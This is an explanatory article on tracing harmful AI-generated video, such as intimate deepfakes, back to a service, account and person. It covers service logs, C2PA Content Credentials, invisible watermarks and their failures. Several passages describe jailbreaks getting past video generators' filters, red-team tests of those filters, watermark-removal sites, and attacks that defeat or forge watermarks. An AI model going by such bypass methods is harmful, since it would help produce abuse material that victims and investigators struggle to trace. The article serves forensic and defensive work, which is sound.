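# Tracing harmful AI-generated video to its source after a service's safeguards fail

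## What has to be established to trace a harmful video?

Commercial video generators turn a written description or a photograph into a short video, usually with sound. The companies that run them forbid some uses, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM), intimate deepfakes (realistic synthetic sexual or nude material of an identifiable person who did not consent to it) and false footage made to deceive. They also build filters to block this material, but the filters sometimes fail. Once a harmful video circulates, the victim, the police, a regulator or the company may need to find out where it came from and who is responsible for it.

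Provenance is the recorded or recoverable history of a file: what made it, when, and what someone changed afterwards. Attribution means linking a video to a particular service, account or person. Good provenance can help with attribution but may not be enough, because a file can carry a complete record of the software that produced it without any record of who typed the request.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines two further terms. A provider is the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Someone who makes an intimate deepfake of a neighbour at home, out of spite, is therefore neither a provider nor a deployer. Technical writers often use "deployer" more loosely, for whoever runs a system and monitors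 its use, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers.

### From request to file

Users of a hosted service never have a copy of the model. They send requests to the provider's computers through an app, a website or an API (a channel for requests from other software) and receive a finished file.

Google Cloud's *Generate videos from text prompts*, a guide for developers, gives a fair idea of the records this creates. The customer signs in, selects a project and sends a prompt (the text describing the wanted video), along with the project's identifier and proof of the right to use the project. The response contains an interaction ID, the model's name, the times of creation and last update, and either the video or the address where the customer can collect it. Google Cloud keeps stored interactions for up to seven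 days. On a separate Google channel for developers, the server deletes a generated video after two days, according to Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*. These periods exist so that customers can fetch their work, and they don't show how long a company keeps records for investigating abuse.

When a video is generated, the service has the account, prompt, model, time and output, which is almost everything an investigator could want. But the investigator often starts with only a copy of the file.

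The safeguards sit along the same path. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the classifiers used with its video generator, Sora 2. These programs, trained to sort content into allowed and forbidden, check the prompt before generation starts. Further checks cover the frames and the audio transcript before the user gets the video. OpenAI tested the checks on finished videos using thousands of hostile prompts, which it ran through a version of the model built to comply. The filters blocked between 95.1% (violence and gore) and 99.7% (self-harm) of the unsafe results. They blocked 96.04% of adult sexual content, or 98.4% where the video used a real person's likeness. At 96%, about 40 of every thousand unsafe videos reaching that last check would get through. This figure can't be taken as the rate for everyday use, because testers wrote the prompts to cause trouble and the prompt check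 would have stopped some of them earlier. The published categories also leave out CSAM.

Google's video model Veo has filters in the same two places. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, a blocked request can return a support code that identifies the category concerned, such as celebrities, sexual content or prohibited content related to child safety. If a provider keeps those codes, it can later check whether an account was refused several times before it got a video. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a safety document from September 2026, describes the same layers for still images. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), a research paper on live video editing, adds controls during generation but acknowledges that imperfect classifiers can reduce the risk and cannot prove that unsafe outputs will never occur.

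A jailbreak is a way of prompting a service to produce what its safeguards should refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that developers have made AI systems in general harder to fool, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. A jailbreak changes little that matters for tracing. It gets a request past the filters, but it does not by itself sign the user out, prevent the request from being timestamped or switch off the step that marks the finished file. Google puts its invisible mark, SynthID, on videos that Veo creates, and a video that slipped past the filter should carry that mark like any other Veo video.

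### The chain of attribution

An investigator must establish five things: that the video is synthetic, which service made it, which account requested it, which person was using the account, and what rule makes someone responsible. Different tools help establish each one.

Content Credentials are digitally signed provenance metadata, attached to a file under an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A visible watermark is a logo or text shown in the picture. An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound that a matching detector can read. A fingerprint is a compact description of the content that the provider computes and stores to identify later copies, without adding anything to the video. A service log is the provider's record of requests and outputs, with the account, time and network address.

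| What has to be established | Tools that bear on it | Where it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| The video is synthetic | Metadata, watermarks, analysis of the picture | The copy has no marks, and the analysis errs |
| A particular service made it | Metadata, watermarks, fingerprint | The generator adds no mark, or another company's app stands in between |
| A particular account requested it | Service log, fingerprint, sometimes a visible watermark | The provider has deleted the record or will not release it |
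| A particular person used the account | Service log, then ordinary police work | Several people share the account, or a thief used it |
| Someone is answerable | Terms of service, law | No rule covers this person, or no court can reach them |

The tools overlap because each fails in different circumstances. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* supports using both metadata and watermarks because metadata can hold more information, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Some tools skip a step in the trace. Until OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, many of its videos carried a moving visible watermark with the creator's name, so a viewer could identify the account without any log. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) also mentions an internal search by image and sound, a type of fingerprinting, which could trace clips back to Sora but which only OpenAI could run.

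When a video has no readable mark, investigators can use traces that the generator leaves in the picture and its motion. In *SAGA*, Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) trained a system to identify a video's origin at five levels of detail: whether it is real or synthetic, whether it was made from text or from an image, which version of the image model Stable Diffusion the generator is built on, which team developed the generator, and which exact generator it was. They first trained the system on a large set of videos labelled only as real or fake, then adapted it using 0.5% of the videos whose source they knew. It told real from synthetic with 99.94% accuracy on 19 generators and 95.39% on a second collection of videos that it had not trained on. It identified the exact generator 94.99% of the time. The coarser levels are useful because an analyst who cannot separate two similar generators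 may still be fairly sure which team developed them.

That 95% does not apply to an arbitrary clip from the internet, because the generators tested were known and are now old. Accuracy for the original Sora was 73.33%, and the Sora scores are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so the test probably contained very few Sora clips. Kundu and colleagues also warn that video compression can hide or destroy the traces. On another benchmark, *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026) reports the right source as the top match in only 20.5% of cases, which was still better than the rival methods it tested. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, a result of this kind looks more like a lead than evidence against anyone, and even a correct one only identifies a model that a great many people use.

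The company that offers a video service may not run the model that generates the video. In *Why was my AI generated asset blocked?*, a help page for the video company Synthesia, Farley explains that some features send the user's prompt to an outside provider's model, such as Google's Veo 3, and that the provider applies its own moderation. A watermark in the resulting video would lead to Google, while the customer's account is with Synthesia. An investigator may therefore need logs from both companies and a way to match their entries.

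Errors also become more serious at later steps. Picking the wrong service means that a company receives a letter and finds nothing, but picking the wrong account puts an uninvolved person under suspicion of a grave crime. A false-positive rate (how often a test reports a match for a video that has none) that is tolerable for sorting real videos from synthetic ones can therefore be far too high for accusing a user. Each step also adds a chance of failure. If, for illustration, each of the four factual steps succeeded 90% of the time given success at the step before, all four would succeed in about 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

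If a provider's own scan or a user's complaint flags a video while it is still on the service, the provider starts with the account and doesn't have to work back to it from the video.

### Four situations that people confuse

Harmful output can arise in at least four different situations, which leave different evidence and raise questions about different people. News reports tend to call all of them jailbreaks.

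In a true jailbreak, a prompt gets past a working safeguard. This is the easiest of the four cases to trace, because the user has an ordinary account and the log should contain the prompt. The prompt is also the best evidence of intent. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, alleges a case of this kind in its suit against Terry Harwood, a user it accuses of designing misleading prompts (Tech Brew, *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, 2026).

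An intruder with stolen credentials uses somebody else's access, whether or not the filters work. Microsoft alleged in 2024 that a group had stolen and used API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software. The log in such a case can be complete and accurate and still point to the victim of the theft.

A service may also permit the content by design, because the company chose to have no safeguard there or to set it loosely. Attention then shifts from the user's cunning to the company's decision. The parties are likely to dispute whether this or a jailbreak occurred, and anyone who alleges a jailbreak has to be able to identify the safeguard that the prompt bypassed. xAI calls Grok a neutral tool under the user's control, but it had also shipped a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and video, and Tech Brew found it unclear what safeguards Harwood was supposed to have bypassed.

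Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that such a model needs no cloud account or API key and leaves no audit trail with a provider. Investigators therefore have no provider logs to request. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Researchers have tried to put identifying patterns into the weights, but making the patterns withstand later changes to the model remains an open problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also finds that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

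An investigator who has only the video often cannot tell which of the four produced it. They may find no watermark because the video came from a local model, because it came from a hosted service that doesn't add one, or because the copy is too degraded for the watermark to be read.

### One invented video

Suppose an intimate deepfake of a schoolteacher turns up in a parents' chat group. The copy is a screen recording of a post that has since been deleted. The original video had Content Credentials when it was generated, but the screen recording is a new file and has none. The teacher's lawyer can't conclude anything from their absence, because plenty of genuine phone footage has none either.

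An analyst concludes that the video is synthetic and probably comes from one of two related models. The invisible watermark happens to have survived the recording, and the provider's detector finds it. If the maker had used an unmarked model on a home computer, the tracing would have ended there, because the analyst would have had good reason to think the video was fake but no company to ask about it.

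The watermark identifies only the provider. The provider's staff search the stored fingerprints and find a match to a request made on 19 February by a small photo-animation app that rents the model. The provider has deleted its copy of the video and never knew who the app's users were. Without the fingerprint, the staff would have had no date and would have had to search every request from that winter.

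The app's company is in another country, and after some weeks it hands over an account name, an email address and a network address. The account belongs to a retired man several hundred kilometres away who has never heard of the teacher. He had used the same password on many sites, and someone else had obtained it. The network address leads the police to a different household, where four people share one connection. The police then use ordinary detective work to find out whose phone held the source photograph, who was at home that evening and who had a grudge, which leads them to a nineteen-year-old former pupil.

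The rules on liability don't fit the man who made the video well. He acted for private reasons, so he is not a deployer under the AI Act. He broke the app's terms of service, but he used another man's account and may never have agreed to them. The remaining options are the criminal law where he lives and any claim the teacher has against him directly. Whether the app's company or the provider shares the blame depends partly on whether he tricked a working filter or simply asked for the video. Only the prompt would show which he did, and the app's company deletes prompts after thirty days.

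## What can Content Credentials prove, and what happens when they are lost?

The lawyer in the invented case had only a screen recording, so they could not read the original video's Content Credentials. With the generator's original file, the lawyer could have used a free checking tool to see which company's system made the video and when, without asking the company. But the credentials apply only to that exact file, and most viewers never receive it because apps and social platforms make new copies.

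### How a provider makes a credential

The generator's software starts by writing assertions, which are statements about the file. For a newly generated file, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) sets a minimum: the time of creation, the name of the software, and a source type. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains the list of source types, which uses "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for pure generator output. A provider can also record the model's name, the prompt, and any reference image. In the teacher's case, recording the reference image could have preserved the photograph that the maker uploaded.

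None of the required fields identifies the user, but C2PA lets providers add their own fields and gives an asset identifier as an example. If the provider also recorded that identifier in its service log, an investigator with the original file could use it to find the matching log entry, and the file would not have to contain the user's name.

The C2PA technical specification (2026) separates assertions that the signer makes from those that the software gathered from elsewhere, such as text that a user typed in. The signer is responsible only for the first group, so an author's name that a user typed in is weak evidence, even inside a correctly signed credential.

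Next, the software ties the assertions to the video with a hash, a short number that it computes from the file's bytes in such a way that any change to the bytes gives a different number. With H for the hash function, the software computes

h = H(all bytes of the file except the excluded parts)

and stores h in an assertion of its own, which C2PA calls a hard binding. Some exclusions are unavoidable because the credential usually sits inside the file, and a hash can't cover the place where the software will later write that same hash. The software then hashes every assertion and lists the results in a record called the claim, whose core is

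C = {H(A₁), H(A₂), …, H(Aₙ)}

Finally, it signs the claim with the provider's secret key. If someone alters the picture, its hash no longer matches h. If they change h to fit the new picture, the hash of the assertion containing h no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also correct the claim, the signature fails. SHA-256, one of the permitted hash functions, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, so a chance match is not a practical concern.

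In C2PA, the assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest when it saves the file and normally keeps the earlier ones, so a clip trimmed in such a program can still contain the generator's original manifest.

A signature on its own shows only that the holder of some key signed the claim. To connect the key with a company, the signer includes a certificate from a certification authority. The checking program, or validator, follows the chain of certificates until it reaches an authority on the C2PA Trust List. To get such a certificate, a product must first pass a security evaluation in C2PA's conformance programme. The certificate covers software or hardware, such as a generator or a camera, and does not identify the person who used it.

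Certificates also expire, so the signer can ask a separate time-stamping authority to confirm when the signature existed. The validator then checks whether the certificate was valid at that time rather than today. Without a timestamp, the credential stops validating when the certificate expires.

### What the validator's answer means

A validator checks the manifest's structure, timestamp, certificate chain, signature and assertion hashes. It may also check whether an authority has revoked the certificate. Then it hashes the video again and compares the result with h. C2PA grades a manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted. "Valid" means, among other things, that nobody has changed the manifest since it was signed, and "trusted" means that the signer's certificate also leads back to an authority the validator accepts. An investigator should insist on "trusted", because a manifest that is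 merely valid could carry any company's name.

A trusted manifest with a matching hash proves that the holder of a certificate for a particular product signed the manifest's statements about the exact file being checked. Those statements may still be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a manifest claiming human authorship can pass every cryptographic check even when an AI model made the picture. This is less of a concern when a harmful video's credential names a generator, because a provider has little reason to declare falsely that its own system made an intimate deepfake.

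A missing credential, as in the lawyer's case, proves nothing about a video's origin. But the World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that missing C2PA metadata can make people trust a file less, which could hurt a victim whose genuine phone footage has none.

### When the signatures themselves failed

The best-documented failure involves a camera, the Nikon Z6 III. Nikon released firmware with C2PA signing on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault on 4 September, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. A photographer, Adam Horshack, had got the camera to sign pictures it should not have signed, including a wholly AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, which then validated as a Nikon photograph. Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that this only stopped new users from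 getting certificates. Cameras that already had one could still sign pictures, so Nikon had to revoke every certificate it had issued.

Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, checked one of Horshack's images with two validators that C2PA lists as conforming. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, the other reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes the online revocation check optional because the query can reveal to an observer which file someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA could have protected privacy better by letting validators download whole lists of revoked certificates, which its specification forbids.

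The same team found that an attacker can replace a credential's trusted timestamp without detection. This matters for tracing because an investigator may use the date to search a provider's logs. The creation time in the generator's assertion is safer to use because the signature covers it. Some credentials also stopped validating over time. An image from a pilot project of the Arizona Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but not a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues blame such failures partly on expired certificates and conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence.

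That conclusion is right for a credential on its own, but it goes further than a tracing inquiry needs. Most of the team's examples concern photographs, where a forger wants to pass off a fake as real or a false date or place as true. In a deepfake inquiry, the credential is mainly a reason to approach a particular company, whose records can then confirm or refute it. The investigator should still save the original file and the validator's full report immediately, because a later check may give a different result.

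### Finding a lost credential again

Any re-encoding, even one that leaves the picture looking the same, changes the bytes and breaks the hard binding. C2PA therefore also allows soft bindings, which identify the content instead of the bytes. A soft binding is either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, and it can lead back to a copy of the manifest that the provider stored elsewhere. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* recommends using the stored copy with both, so that one can work where the other fails. (The initiative is an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard.)

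Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a system in which a program reads an identifier from the watermark in a picture and sends it to an online store. The store returns the identifiers of matching manifests, and the program can then retrieve the manifest. With a fingerprint, the program instead searches the store for a close match.

A recovered manifest's signature is as valid as before, but the manifest's link to the copy being examined is weaker. The hash in the manifest was computed from the original file and won't match a screen recording, so the link depends on a watermark or fingerprint, and either can be wrong. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* warns of deliberate collisions, in which someone crafts content so that it is linked to the history of an unrelated legitimate file. C2PA forbids the use of a soft binding (a watermark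 or fingerprint) as a hard binding (a cryptographic hash). To check a match, a person can compare the suspect video with the thumbnail that many manifests include.

Recovery also works only if the provider has already added a mark or computed a fingerprint, stored the manifest, and let others search the store. In the teacher's case, the provider had kept fingerprints for its own use, so the lawyer still had to ask the company.

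### Sora 2, from launch to closure

OpenAI launched Sora 2 and its app on 30 September 2025. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), it promised that every output would have a visible watermark at launch and that all Sora videos would embed C2PA metadata. OpenAI also had internal search tools. Within days of the launch, half a dozen websites were offering to remove the visible watermark, according to 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*.

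The metadata should have been the second line of defence, but OpenAI did not add it to every video. A user who ran the official C2PA tools on downloads from Sora's website found metadata on a video without the visible watermark, but none on videos with the watermark, the only kind available without the $200-a-month Pro plan. The user checked only a few files, but if they were representative, most users received videos whose only readable mark was the visible watermark.

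Journalists at The Washington Post did find credentials in a Sora clip they generated for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". Both results could be correct if the files came from different plans or download routes, or if OpenAI changed the software in between. The newspaper also found that Sora's version for software developers added neither the watermark nor the credentials. This is a serious gap for tracing, because a video from a developer's app gives no hint of either OpenAI or the app's developer.

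Sora's content safeguards were failing in the same weeks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims that had spread between 24 September and 10 October 2025. According to NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora*, the service produced videos for 16 of them, 11 at the first attempt. The sample was small, and NewsGuard left out claims about named public officials, whom Sora's policy was not to depict. Still, the test shows that false news footage was easy to get from Sora, so a great deal depended on the marks that the service promised to put on all its output.

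NewsGuard then tested whether chatbots could recognise such videos. With the visible watermark in place, Grok missed 30% of them, ChatGPT 7.5% and Gemini none. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that without the watermark, Grok missed 95%, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. The chatbots had evidently been relying on the watermark. They have newer versions now, but asking a chatbot about a video is no substitute for using a validator, which reads the signed data.

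At launch, OpenAI said that all Sora videos carried visible watermarks, but by 23 March 2026 it said only that "many outputs" did. It repeated that all Sora videos embedded C2PA metadata. It also said that videos made from uploaded photographs of people, the kind most relevant to intimate deepfakes, would always have a watermark when shared. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026. Copies of Sora videos still circulate, and most of those that went through a social platform have probably lost their credentials.

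### What the platforms did with credentials

The Washington Post posted its Sora clip to eight social platforms with the default settings. None kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to open. One clip isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but the loss of credentials on all eight platforms suggests that removal was routine.

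Platforms can remove the manifest unintentionally. They convert uploads into several sizes and formats, and software that does not support the standard drops the manifest during conversion. To preserve the history, a platform would have to sign a new manifest for each converted copy and include the original manifest as its source.

Larger audits have measured labels, the notices that viewers see. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, made 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms for an audit published in October 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best on images, at 55%, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool.

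The newest audit of platform labels is Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from March 2026. A journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* traces many of the remaining failures to incompatible formats. Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Meta put the information in an unsigned IPTC field.

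| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognised, according to IPTC |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All content from Google and OpenAI, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's credentials and Meta's field, but not Google's credentials |
| YouTube | About 50% | All content from OpenAI, but not Meta's field |
| TikTok | About one third | Not Meta's field |
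| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Meta's field on some images, no C2PA data |

The two best scores are what a platform would get if it read two of the three companies' formats perfectly and the third not at all, assuming each company supplied about a third of the sample. If that explains the scores, the problem is mostly unfinished engineering, which the companies could fix by agreeing on versions. The percentages combine images and videos, so the rate for video alone may differ. They also cover only material that the generators had marked or were supposed to mark, and platforms would do worse on video from a local model that doesn't mark its output.

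A label helps viewers more than investigators, because it shows only that a video is AI-generated, which is the first step in tracing it. The name of the service is in the manifest, which the platform may have discarded. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Police who find a copy without credentials online can therefore ask the platform whether it recorded a credential when the user uploaded the file.

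They can also use the provider's own detector, if there is one. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors at thirteen companies that make generative tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the companies appeared to have none. Only one of the six detectors they found identified all the images that its own company's tool had generated.

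## How do invisible video watermarks work, and what do they survive?

An invisible watermark is part of the picture, so it usually remains when a platform discards a video's metadata. The provider's software embeds the watermark by changing the pixels very slightly, in a pattern that represents a short string of bits (zeros and ones), perhaps a few dozen to a few hundred. A matching detector can look for that string in a copy made months later. The string may indicate only that the provider's system made the video.

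A provider can embed the watermark in the frames after the model generates them, or in the random noise from which the model starts.

### Marking the finished frames

*Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the first kind, which Meta released with its code. It consists of two neural networks. The embedder produces a faint pattern from a frame and a 96-bit message, and the extractor estimates the 96 bits from a frame.

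The software first shrinks the frame to 256 by 256 pixels, so that the embedder can work quickly on a video of any size. It then enlarges the resulting pattern to the frame's own dimensions and adds it to the picture:

marked frame = original frame + α × enlarged pattern

The number α sets the strength of the mark. A larger α makes the message easier to recover but also makes the pattern easier to see. Fernandez and colleagues found that, at the strength they tested, the marks were imperceptible at first glance, but most were visible on close inspection, especially in flat areas such as skies. They also warn that the artefacts can annoy viewers even when a video scores very high on the usual measures of picture quality.

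Computing a new pattern for every frame would take too long, so Video Seal's embedder computes one for every fourth frame and copies it to the next three. Leaving those three frames unmarked would be just as fast, but the extractor would then have to find the message among many unmarked frames, and compression would weaken the message further. Copying a pattern across more than four frames would save more time with little loss of robustness. However, the pattern follows the content of the frame it was computed for, so the copies can show up as shadows or flicker in a fast-moving scene. *Pixel Seal* (2025), a later method, instead groups neighbouring frames inside the embedder and reports the same robustness and picture quality as marking every frame separately.

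The extractor gives each bit in each frame a positive or negative score, and scores further from zero are generally more reliable. The software averages each bit's scores over all the frames, then reads a positive average as one and a negative average as zero. Because every frame contains the whole message, a copy that has lost some frames has fewer scores to average but no gap in the message. In Fernandez and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose with the number of frames, so a longer clip is easier to identify than a very short one.

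The mark can survive editing because the networks that embed and extract it were trained on damaged frames. Meta's researchers trained the embedder and extractor together, randomly cropping, rotating, brightening, blurring or compressing the marked frames before passing them to the extractor. The training rewarded the networks for recovering the message and penalised them for changing the picture too much. Training normally requires calculating how a small change in the pattern would affect the compressed result, which standard video compression software does not allow. The researchers therefore gave the extractor frames that really had been compressed, but calculated the adjustments to the embedder as if compression had left the frames unchanged.

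### Marking the starting noise

Many video generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. *VideoShield* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) hides a message in that starting noise, so it requires no extra training of the model and no changes to the finished frames.

The starting noise is a large set of numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of them are negative. VideoShield takes 512 message bits, makes many copies of each, and encrypts the copies with a secret key, which yields one random-looking bit for every number in the noise. Where the encrypted bit is zero, the software draws the number from the negative half of the bell curve, and where it is one, from the positive half. Let f be the height of the bell curve at a given value. Each half on its own has to be twice as high, 2f, to contain all the probability.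 Since zeros and ones are equally likely, the height at any value is

½ × 2f + ½ × 0 = f

which is the ordinary bell curve. The noise has the same statistics as any other starting noise, so the message should not reduce the quality of the video.

To find the message, the software runs the generator backwards. It converts the frames into the model's internal representation and estimates, step by step, the noise the video started from. The sign of each number in that noise gives an encrypted bit. The software decrypts these bits with the key, then determines each of the 512 message bits by a majority vote among its copies. In Hu and colleagues' tests, each message bit had 128 copies with ModelScope and 512 with Stable Video Diffusion, so the software can recover a bit even when it misreads many of the copies.

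Running a model backwards takes a lot of computation and requires both the model and the key, so in practice only the provider, or someone it trusts with both, could check a commercial video this way. Video Seal's extractor is a small separate program that takes about a tenth of a second on a graphics processor to process each second of video.

VideoShield could also help a deepfake inquiry by indicating which parts of the picture were altered after generation, such as a replaced face. The encrypted bits differ from place to place in the picture, so a region where they no longer match was probably altered. Hu and colleagues measured a score of 0.906 out of 1 for this method on ModelScope videos, but it fell to an average of 0.672 when the altered videos also went through compression, blurring and similar changes. Investigators would therefore need to be cautious about a map of altered regions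 made from a widely shared copy.

### How many matching bits are enough?

A damaged copy rarely gives back the message perfectly, so the provider has to decide how many errors to accept. Suppose that it puts the same message of n bits into every video. The detector extracts n bits from a suspect video and counts how many agree with the message. A video with no mark should give random bits, each with a one-half chance of agreeing, like a series of coin tosses. If the provider declares a match when at least k bits agree, the false-positive rate is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

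P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n.

Take a message of 48 bits. An unmarked video will agree on about 24 of them. If the provider requires 41, the number of bit strings that would pass is

C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48) = 87,825,941

out of 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion. The false-positive rate is 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, about 3 false alarms in 10 million checks of unmarked videos, and a marked video can lose seven bits and still be found. If the provider required only 40 matches, it would catch a few more damaged copies, but the false alarms would rise to about 17 in 10 million.

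A longer message can tolerate more damage. To keep the false-alarm rate below one in a million, a 48-bit message needs 41 matching bits, or 85%. Video Seal's 96-bit message needs 72, or 75%, which gives about 5 false alarms in 10 million. VideoShield's 512-bit message needs only about 61%. The percentage of bits a system recovers therefore means little without the length of its message.

The formula assumes that the bits extracted from an unmarked video are random, like independent coin tosses. Fernandez and colleagues use it to compare methods and call it a conceptual tool. That limit is sensible because the extractor is a neural network, and some kinds of genuine footage might push several of its bits in the same direction. A provider that wants to quote its false-positive rate as evidence should also measure it on unmarked videos, and would need tens of millions of them to confirm a rate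 as low as 3 in 10 million.

The calculation also assumes that the detector compares each video with only one message. If the provider identifies accounts by giving each its own code, the detector compares each video with many codes, so a chance match is more likely.

### What ordinary handling does to the mark

Fernandez and colleagues tested Video Seal on videos from SA-V, a varied collection filmed in several countries. They marked the videos, altered them, and tried to recover the 96 bits. The last column of the table gives the average base-10 logarithm of the chance that an unmarked video would match equally well. A value of −6 means one in a million, and lower numbers are better.

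| Change to the marked video | Bits recovered correctly | Logarithm of the chance of such a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | −26.8 |
| Reduced to 55% of its width and height | 99% | −26.9 |
| Cropped to about half its area | 97% | −24.0 |
| Cropped to about 30% of its area | 80% | −9.7 |
| Rotated by 10 degrees | 94% | −20.9 |
| H.264 compression, level 30 | 97% | −24.3 |
| H.264 compression, level 40 | 89% | −16.7 |
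| H.264 compression, level 50 | 72% | −6.6 |
| H.265 compression, level 40 | 76% | −8.6 |
| H.265 compression, level 50 | 54% | −1.0 |

H.264 and H.265 are common formats for re-encoding video, and a higher compression level means a smaller file and a worse picture. A widely used H.264 encoder defaults to level 23, so level 30 is harsher than normal, and level 50 is close to the top of the scale. The results suggest that Video Seal's mark should still be easy to find after a single ordinary upload or a crop that keeps half the picture. Averages of 72% and 76% are close to the 75% threshold worked out above, so a detector with that threshold would find the mark in some videos and miss it in others. At 54%, the extractor does little better than chance. It also failed on frames turned by 90 degrees, so an analyst should turn a sideways video upright before checking it.

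A video that has passed through several apps has usually been altered more than once. The closest test to this combined H.264 compression at level 30, a crop to half the area and a halving of the brightness, and the extractor still recovered 89% of the bits. Fernandez and colleagues give two figures for the probability of such a match occurring by accident, 10^−16.6 in their detailed results and 10^−6.1 in their discussion, but even the higher probability is roughly one in a million. With a wider range of compression levels, the same combination left 73% of the bits correct on average.

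These numbers apply to only one method. TrustMark, an older image watermark that Fernandez and colleagues adapted to video, did better than Video Seal under H.264 compression at level 40, with 94% of its bits correct. After a crop to half the area, it recovered only 55%, compared with Video Seal's 97%. Two other methods, MBRS and CIN, fell to chance level after the same crop, which they attribute to training that never included changes to the picture's geometry. A provider that calls its watermark "robust" therefore gives little information unless it also lists the changes it tested.

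Hu and colleagues tested VideoShield on at least 200 videos from each of two models. They recovered practically all 512 bits from undamaged videos. After a range of distortions, they still recovered an average of 98.3% of the bits for ModelScope and 95.5% for Stable Video Diffusion, far above the 61% required for a message of this length. But the clips had only 16 frames and were 256 or 512 pixels across, and both generators are now old. A commercial service would have to repeat the tests on full-length videos from its own model before relying on such figures.

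Dropped frames seem to be a smaller problem than compression, although the evidence is indirect. Hu and colleagues removed frames from videos, then used their software to work out each remaining frame's original position. It was right every time for ModelScope and 93.6% of the time for Stable Video Diffusion. They did not report how much of the message survived, but the software could not have placed the frames without recovering much of the signal from them. Video Seal should also withstand dropped frames, since each frame contains the full message.

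Screen recording matters more in practice, but there is less evidence about it, and Fernandez and colleagues did not test it. An app that records a phone's screen typically rescales the picture, includes or cuts off some of its edges and compresses the result, so the combined test above is the nearest substitute. Filming the screen with a second device is harsher because it adds a slant, reflections and interference from the screen's pixels. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reported that Google's SynthID failed on a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. One still image can't establish how often this happens with video, but it is a good reason not to treat a negative result on a filmed screen as evidence that the video was never marked.

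Deliberate removal is a harder test for watermarks than ordinary handling. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) cites a benchmark in which every video watermark, including Video Seal and VideoShield, failed completely against attackers who fully understood the system and remained vulnerable to attackers who knew less.

An investigator can improve the odds of detecting the watermark by looking for an earlier copy of the video. The earliest upload, or the file on the first recipient's phone, has probably been compressed fewer times than a copy forwarded through many group chats.

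### What Google has disclosed about SynthID

SynthID is the watermark investigators are most likely to encounter, because Google puts it on its own output and other companies have adopted it. Google DeepMind (2024) announced text and video versions in May 2024 and promised a detailed research paper and open code for the text version. Google has released much less information about the video version than Meta has about Video Seal.

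Google says SynthID embeds its mark in the pixels of images and video and in the frequencies of sound, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). This explanation doesn't specify how many bits the mark contains, how the software spreads it across frames, or how many bits must match. Rijo also found no accuracy rates in the documents for Google's public detector.

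The best published figure is for still images. In October 2025, DeepMind researchers reported on SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for outside partners. According to Rijo, it detected 99.72% of marked images under the worst of the alterations the researchers tried, compared with 83.37% for the next best method, with the false-positive rate set at 0.1%. These results come from Google's own testing and can't be applied to video, where compression is heavier and works across frames.

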